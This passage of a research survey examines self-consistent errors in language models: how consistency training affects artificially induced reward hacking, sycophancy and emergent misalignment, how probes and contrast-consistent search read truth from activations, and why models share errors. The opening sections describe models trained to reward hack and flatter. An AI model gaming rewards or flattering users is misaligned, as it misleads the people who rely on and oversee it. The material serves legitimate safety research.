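Another experiment varied the number of candidate answers from 1 to 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reward hack. With one candidate there is nothing to select, yet reward hacking fell as much, or nearly as much, as with several. With diverse decoding, using two or four candidates increased reward hacking.

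The source of the training answers mattered more. When the researchers replaced half of them with answers from a Llama model of the same size without the induced flaw, reward hacking fell further. When they used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model instead, the reduction almost disappeared, even though those answers were better.

The clearest test was a control in which each model trained on its own greedy answers, with no scoring, selection or revision. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with many of the consistency methods. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is the shift in the answers the model trains on, but say a full causal explanation is still missing. Chua and colleagues found a similar effect in their control, where retraining the model on its own replies weakened several biases.

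Sycophancy is the exception. Training on greedy answers left it almost unchanged on average (−0.7 points), while four of the five answer-writing methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selection strengthen sycophancy, but it is fairly thin evidence. In a paired comparison with the greedy control, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse (p = 0.042). Self-refinement and self-rewarding don't choose among several answers, so the theorem about selection doesn't apply to them. In a further test where a separate reward model chose the training answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs but rose by just 1.5 points on average.

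### Brittle and stable faults

A fault is brittle if it tends to disappear when the prompt or the sampling changes slightly, and stable if it persists through such changes. Africa and Mani propose that consistency pressure removes brittle faults and can entrench stable ones. Frequency can't explain the difference, because reward hacking and sycophancy started at nearly the same average rate. These results therefore differ from the collapse under majority-vote rewards, which reinforce the most common answer.

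The evidence about stability comes from comparing the training answers of two Llama models of different sizes. The KL divergence between the two sets of answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms, from repeating a question to guessing the test cases. This shows that reward hacking was more varied, but the explanation depends on whether one model's fault persists when the prompt changes, which the comparison doesn't measure.

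The results for emergent misalignment fit the idea somewhat better, because the worst behaviour was harder to remove, at least in absolute terms. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it matched human values. Most of the improvement came from replies that had scored between 20 and 40, while the share below 20 fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

Whether a fault counts as brittle also depends on which prompt changes the training uses. Training across wordings can reveal a disagreement even when repeated samples from one prompt all match, but the disagreement doesn't show which answer is correct. If a model gave the same wrong answer across both repeated samples and rewordings, neither method would have a disagreement to train on.

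A flaw that consistency training weakens in smaller models may persist in larger ones. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, the answer-writing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking survives consistency training in larger models because they carry it out more coherently. They didn't test this, and the ten runs for each flaw started from only two flawed models.

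All of these flaws were artificial, and the sycophantic models of up to 20 billion parameters learned theirs from only about 20 examples. The effect of consistency training also depended heavily on post-training. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base model but changed it by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. A false belief learned from thousands of documents may respond differently.

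## What internal states reveal about repeated errors

If a model always answers Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, more samples can't show why, but its activations might. They could represent Canberra as the right answer even though the model writes Sydney. They could represent Sydney as right, which would mean that the model has learned a falsehood. Or they might not consistently support either city, so that Sydney is only a default. A developer could correct the error by reading the activations only in the first case.

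### How a probe works

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. They had models answer questions, labeled each reply right or wrong using an answer key, and recorded the activations at one layer and one token of each reply. The probe is a small classifier that predicts the label from these activations, and its performance depends on which token is used. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the reply but 0.85 at the end of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. The best method that used only output probabilities reached 0.75.

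Most such probes are linear. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the probability that a statement is true as

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations (4,096 numbers per layer in Llama-3.1-8B), *μ* is its average over the training examples, and *w* is a list of weights learned in training. For example, if there were only two activations, with *h* − *μ* = (2, −1) and *w* = (1, 0.5), then *z* would be 1.5 and the probability would be 82%. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because statements whose activations lie further along it get a higher probability of being true.

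A probe can do well on new examples from its own dataset without detecting truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same results. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

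Testing a probe on other datasets can expose such shortcuts. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on the others, most of the probes scored above chance but rarely beat the output probabilities. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

A probe might also predict errors just by recognising hard questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates features of the question that any model could detect, such as its topic, from signals found only in the answering model. If a probe on a different model's activations predicts the errors equally well, the answering model's activations add no predictive information.

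### Choosing between sampled answers

Question difficulty can't explain a probe's success when it compares several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and had the probe pick the one it rated most likely to be right. They also sorted the questions by how the model's answers varied. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

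| Pattern in the 30 samples | Greedy answer | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Right and wrong about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, never right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |

The biggest gain over voting came on questions where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once. In one example, the model was asked to name the town in southeast Wales that became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once, and the probe picked Blaenavon. For the three other models, the probe's accuracy on questions with this pattern of answers was 27–43%.

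A random sample is a weak comparison here, because a rule that gave each town a random score would also pick Blaenavon half the time. But on questions that the model mostly gets right, such a rule would often pick the rare wrong answer, while the probe was right 89% of the time.

Tan and colleagues' test would often count Caerleon as a self-consistent error. If the model answers Blaenavon once in 30 samples on average, a set of 15 samples will contain only Caerleon about 60% of the time. But a probe can't select the right answer if it never appears in the samples, so this experiment can't show whether the model represents that answer.

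The probe also rejected some right answers that voting would have kept, so its overall advantage was small. For Mistral without instruction tuning, voting beat the probe 65% to 62%.

Activations revealed less about self-consistent errors than about scattered ones. Probes used to identify the pattern of answers to a question from a single greedy answer had AUROCs of 0.84–0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for those with one dominant wrong answer. This fits the earlier finding that probes detect self-consistent errors less well.

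Surface features can sometimes identify correct answers as well as a probe can. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers and found a correct one on 34 of 39 questions. Random choice would have found one on 23. A rule that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line succeeded on 35. Many of the wrong samples contained no readable answer, so avoiding those was often enough to find a correct one.

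### Right answers that a model almost never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for knowledge that sampling can't reach by adding the right answer to the list of answers the models generated. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and one greedy answer, and a language model marked them right or wrong.

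They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score *S* ranks right answers *a* above wrong ones *ã*. If Ω is the set of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer to question *q*, then

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its internal states. If the probe gives a higher *K* than the output probabilities do, the model has "hidden knowledge". One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Output probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

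Across all the questions, *K* averaged 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the right answer was added, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on about a sixth of these questions, or 9% of all questions. For the rest, the result doesn't show whether the model had learned a falsehood or nothing at all. The 1,000 wrong answers to a question also didn't have to match each other, so not all of these errors were self-consistent.

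The probe's training probably doesn't explain the 9%. The probe was trained on right answers from greedy decoding and wrong answers sampled at high temperature, so it may have learned to favour answers to which the model assigns high probability. That would lower the rank of an answer that the model never gives. However, the added names came from a database and may have looked tidier than the sampled ones. Adding equally tidy false names would show whether tidiness affected the ranking.

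Hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if correct answers missing from the samples had been added, but adding them requires an answer key.

### Confident errors that depend on the prompt

A model may also get a question wrong in one context and right in another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at temperature 0.5. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test, and Bob will answer.

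Some of the resulting errors were confident. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10–40% of the errors fell on the confident side. These confident errors also tended to recur. Of those that Mistral-7B-Instruct made on TriviaQA with either introduction, 36% occurred with both. For random selections of the same number of errors, the overlap was only 8%.

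Such errors can survive repeated sampling but disappear when the context changes. They can't come from simple ignorance, because the model gave the right answer six times. It is less clear whether the model still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, because the experiment examined only outputs and didn't probe internal states. Another weakness is that the Alice and Bob introduction describes Alice as the smarter student and Bob as only needing to pass, so a model writing as Bob might give a wrong answer because a mediocre student would. The child's introduction gives no such reason for a wrong answer.

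The study deliberately excludes questions on which a model is certain of a false answer in every context.

### How much is already in the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that much of the knowledge that seems hidden inside a model is present in its output scores. They asked Qwen3 models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a small change in meaning had made the other half invalid. The smallest model answered YES every time, so it was perfectly self-consistent but right exactly half the time. A probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

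The margin is the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO just before it answers:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. Suppose the margin is around 4 for valid conclusions and around 2 for invalid ones. The model will say YES to both, but anyone who sees the margins can separate them by moving the threshold from 0 to 3. In the experiment, a threshold of about 2.9 raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The results by size were:

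| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew, but it still detected some information that the answers did not reflect. On the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time. The largest model's written answers were worse mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

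Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions themselves, since some invalid ones sounded implausible. A probe without access to the premises still scored 0.817. On conclusions that used the same words but swapped the roles of two things, its score fell to 0.592, while the probe on the full text scored 0.915.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. They compared answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The two studies also used very different tasks. Models may leave more knowledge unexpressed when recalling an obscure record label than when checking an argument whose premises are in the prompt.

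Villuri and colleagues also tested models on writing conclusions instead of judging them. In this test, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the AUROC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probe.

### Searching for truth without an answer key

All the probes so far need labelled examples of right and wrong answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction from consistency alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

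1. Add "Yes" and then "No" to each question, which makes two statements that can't both be true.
2. Record the model's activations for each statement, and subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements so that the probe can't simply detect the added word.
3. Train a probe that gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ and has the lowest possible average loss.

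The loss for one question is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving both statements 50%. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of 0, but so do 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher test accuracy, but they also suggest a way to choose without labels.

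Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to remove a bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have kept the right answer while its output changed. Correctly answered questions in the prompt had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop rather than the false content.

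#### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

The argument for the method is that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. (Farquhar later led the study of semantic entropy.) Let *h* be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then

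$$L = \big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0$$

The feature could be whether the question mentions an animal. The proof shows that such a probe can exist but not that training will find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

Researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Without the extra words, probes found by contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews well. When the words were added, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes perfectly identified which word had been added instead.

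In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion from a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's verdict. The researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. A further experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. Its prompt explained instead that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still predicted Alice's answers about companies, though the simpler methods mostly didn't.

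Burns argued that if only a few features were consistent in this way, someone could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and that each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising activations within clusters to reduce the influence of prominent but irrelevant features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this method in a limited way and found that it didn't change the overall conclusions. The same study added distracting features to grade-school mathematics problems. A cue related to sycophancy lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage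 points, while punctuation changes mostly lowered it by less than 5. Unsupervised methods seem to find whatever is most prominent to the model. Internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a compatible set of labels, has a similar limit.

### Truth directions in larger models

Truth seems to become easier to read from activations as models grow, though the evidence is patchy. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark reported directions in Llama 2 models that separated true statements from false ones across several datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with a baseline that sees only the wording of the statements:

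| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Both models' probes transferred very well from number comparisons to translations, and wording can't explain that transfer. But when trained only on "larger than" statements, the smaller model's probe got nearly every "smaller than" statement wrong. It had apparently learned something like "the first number is bigger". The larger model's probe didn't reverse its answers this way, but it was hardly better than guessing.

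*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe, which uses only the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, did worse than an ordinary trained probe in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but about equally well in the larger versions. Villuri and colleagues found that probes were nearly perfect from 4 billion parameters upward, and that the accuracy of the models' output caught up with that of the probes.

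None of these comparisons focuses on questions that a model consistently gets wrong, so a clearer truth direction may mostly reflect the facts that larger models have learned correctly. Simhi and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

Post-training seems to affect a model's confidence more than the contents of its activations. After the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 50%. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 90%. The bias towards YES that Villuri and colleagues found in the smallest Qwen3 model was already present before post-training, and the 4-billion-parameter model did not have it at that stage.

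### Telling the three cases apart

The tests differ in which explanations for a steady "Sydney" they can support:

| Test | Evidence that the model represents Canberra as right | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe chooses among samples | It picks a rare "Canberra" | The right answer may never have appeared |
| A probe ranks an added answer | It puts "Canberra" first | The model may have learned a falsehood or nothing, or the probe may be too weak |
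| The question appears in another context | The model answers "Canberra" there | Some untested context might still produce it |
| Someone compares output scores | "Canberra" scores higher once a general bias is removed | A probe might find more |
| Contrast-consistent search | None by itself, since the direction may track another feature | Nearly everything |

A failed search for the truth is not enough to show that a model has learned a falsehood. A probe would also have to favour the false answer across different wordings, contexts and languages, and the model's answers to related questions should fit that belief. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) proposes testing part of this by comparing a question's internal representations across paraphrases, formats, contexts and languages, without using the model's answers or correctness labels. Large changes would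 suggest that the model has no stable answer, but if the changes are small, the test would not show which answer the model holds.

A probe may also learn what people believe instead of what is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues that distinguishes a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements that people judge correctly. A direction for "true" and a direction for "most people think so" would both fit the labels perfectly. But if most people believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the second direction would classify that statement as true and confirm the model's mistake.

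Researchers can use popular misconceptions to check whether a probe has found the direction for truth or the one for popular belief, because they know the truth and know that many people don't. But if their labels contain the misconception, training will favour the direction for popular belief. On questions that nobody can yet answer, they have no labels to show which direction the probe has found.

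## Common misconceptions and errors shared between models

A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital may have learned the mistake from people who make it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the text a model learned to predict. Training rewards such answers, so they expected models that predict text better to give more of them. Mistakes that come from poor learning, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123, should become rarer as models get larger.

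To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest promised seven years of bad luck. The overall results for GPT-3 were:

| Parameters | True answers | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
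| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The larger models gave more false answers and fewer true ones. The whole decline in true answers came from replies such as "I have no comment" (last column), which Lin and colleagues counted as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly.

Other tests better support the idea of imitation. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they had to choose an answer. They did better on versions of the questions with one to three words changed to make them ordinary trivia. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores, as expected if the errors came from learned falsehoods and not just from odd phrasing.

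### What happened to the trend

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. The trend reversed in these models, with the largest versions doing better. In January 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, reported that scores now seemed to rise with size even in models without post-training. Post-training helped further, since base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, was probably close to human performance.

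Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA should be treated with some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The creators then made a version with two options per question, but *judging by the cover* describes a classifier that can tell the true answers in that version from the false ones using six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. The classifier shows that a shortcut exists, but doesn't show that models use it. Nearly all the models did better with two options than with more, although the extra options should have made the original shortcut easier.

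Small models still do fairly badly on TruthfulQA. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), which fine-tuned several models for an unrelated experiment, reports scores of 46%, 57% and 56% on a multiple-choice version for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the open-answer tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered about 76% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. Models still give false answers to such questions, but larger models no longer seem to do so more often. One possible reason is that the text that spreads a superstition about mirrors also contains many explanations that it is a superstition, and a better model can learn both.

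### Rare facts and popular falsehoods

A model can also be wrong about something that hardly anyone has written about. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn.

They argue that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. In a simplified setting, they prove that for a well-calibrated base model, approximately,

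$$\text{error rate} \gtrsim \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once}$$

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, about 20% of similar questions will concern a birthday that the text never gave. The model has learned to answer such questions with a date, so it gives one anyway. The bound doesn't apply to a model that post-training has taught to say "I don't know", since it no longer imitates the text.

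Grading discourages that answer, however. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining. A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from declining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With confidence *p*, the expected score for answering is

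$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so the 30% guess has an expected score of −1.8. A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example of the current incentive. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declines more often and makes far fewer errors.

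Kalai and colleagues treat falsehoods copied from the training text as a separate cause of error, one that post-training has reduced for some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Copied falsehoods should produce more repeated errors than guesses do. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, two samples will match only one time in 365, whereas a misconception usually has one attractive wrong answer.

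Several results fit this prediction. *Rethinking Hallucinations* found that errors on TruthfulQA mostly persist when the prompt changes. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, though it also lost some correct answers. At least some of their errors about obscure facts therefore varied between attempts.

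A guess can also become a repeated error. Rewarding accuracy favours always giving the most likely answer, even if it is a date with a probability of only 2%. This may explain Falcon-7B's matching but mostly wrong birth dates, although the low randomness in that experiment could also explain them. Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training as possible causes.

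Comparing answers from two models is more likely to expose a made-up date than a common misconception. Both models were probably trained on text containing the misconception, but there is no particular reason for them to make up the same date. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles.

### When two models are both wrong

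On multiple-choice tests, different models choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed results from two public leaderboards, run by Hugging Face and by Stanford (HELM). For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. The last two rows of this table apply their statistical model to pairs from different companies:

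| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Matches expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Average share of matches | 42% | 60% |
| Two models of average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Two models one standard deviation more accurate | 45% | 74% |

More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies. The effect of accuracy was large on HELM and small on Hugging Face, where sharing a company and sharing an architecture each raised the likelihood by about 7 percentage points.

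Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 questions in a test, and both models in a pair give the true answer to all of them. The test records 20 matching errors. If two weak models are also both wrong on 200 correctly marked questions and give the same wrong answer on half of them, they match on 120 of 220 shared errors, or 55%. If two strong models are both wrong on only 40 correctly marked questions and again match on half, they match on 40 of 60, or 67%. The strong models look more alike, although their real errors match no more often.

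Questions that every model fails are the most suspect, because the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. A faulty key could explain the questions where the models all gave the same answer, but it is unlikely to explain those where their answers were scattered.

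#### Correcting for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different measure, which covers all questions and not just those that both models fail. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the models give option *o* the probabilities *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*), the observed agreement is

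$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. With *n* options per question, the agreement expected by chance and the final score are

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. For example, two models that each put all their probability on one option per question might agree on 80% of four-option questions. If both are 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33% and the score is 0.70. If both are 80% accurate, chance agreement is 65% and the score is 0.42.

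Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the rise was steeper in instruction-tuned models. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

But two models can score high without giving the same wrong answers. Suppose two 80% accurate models fail exactly the same questions, but each chooses at random among the three wrong options. They agree on 80% + 20%/3, or about 87%, of the questions, and their score is 0.62. Yet they give different answers on two thirds of the questions they fail, so comparing the answers would reveal an error there. The measure combines failing the same questions with giving the same wrong answers, and the second matters more for catching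 errors.

### Why one study found so little overlap

The trend towards shared errors seems hard to square with the result by Tan and colleagues that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Most of the difference could come from what each study divides by. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, model A makes 200 errors, all self-consistent, and model B makes 100. Both are wrong on 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 36, and B repeats that answer in every sample on 20. Three measures of overlap then give very different results:

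| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among questions that both get wrong | 36 / 60 | 60% |
| Matches among questions that at least one gets wrong | 36 / 240 | 15% |
| A's self-consistent errors that B always repeats | 20 / 200 | 10% |

Kim and colleagues used the first measure, and Tan and colleagues used the last. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second, applied to pairs of individual samples. The low figure includes all the questions that Llama got right, probably many, since it is the larger model. The figure also excludes cases where Llama usually made the same mistake but sometimes gave another answer.

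Question format probably contributes as well. The Kim and Goel studies used multiple-choice questions, while the Tan study used open-ended ones. A list of options limits the ways to be wrong and may lead a model to a mistake it wouldn't have made unprompted. Models can also agree because they favour the same letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in which questions each of 24 models got wrong. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small Llama model.

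Models still make correlated errors on open-ended questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models. On two of the question sets, pooling 15 models reduced their bias by a factor of at most 1.04, compared with the 3.87 expected if their errors were independent. Removing suspected mistakes in the answer key made little difference.

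*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Numerical errors can also be highly correlated without being identical, so neither figure can be compared directly with how often models give the same answer.

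The age of the models explains little of the conflict, because Goel and colleagues used the same generation of Qwen and Llama models as Tan and colleagues, including Llama-3.1-70B. Newer models still share errors on multiple-choice tests. In a small exploratory test on GPQA, Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and two of three newer Claude models showed high agreement on the same wrong answers more often than chance predicted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. We still lack a test of the same recent models on the same questions in both formats, with one measure of overlap.

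### When a second model adds evidence

Suppose model A gives the same answer in every sample, and model B also gives that answer every time. By Bayes' theorem, B's agreement is evidence that the answer is right to the extent that B is more likely to repeat A's right answers than its wrong ones. If B repeats 80% of A's steady right answers (an assumed figure) and 9.6% of its steady errors, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 8. If B repeats 40% of the errors, the factor is only 2. A second model can therefore be useful even if its errors are not fully independent of the first's, as long as it repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. Huemer proposed this weaker condition for witnesses. Disagreement is also useful, but it doesn't show which model is right.

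Adding models to a vote improves accuracy less than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Fifteen independent models that were each only 70% accurate would have produced a correct majority about 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

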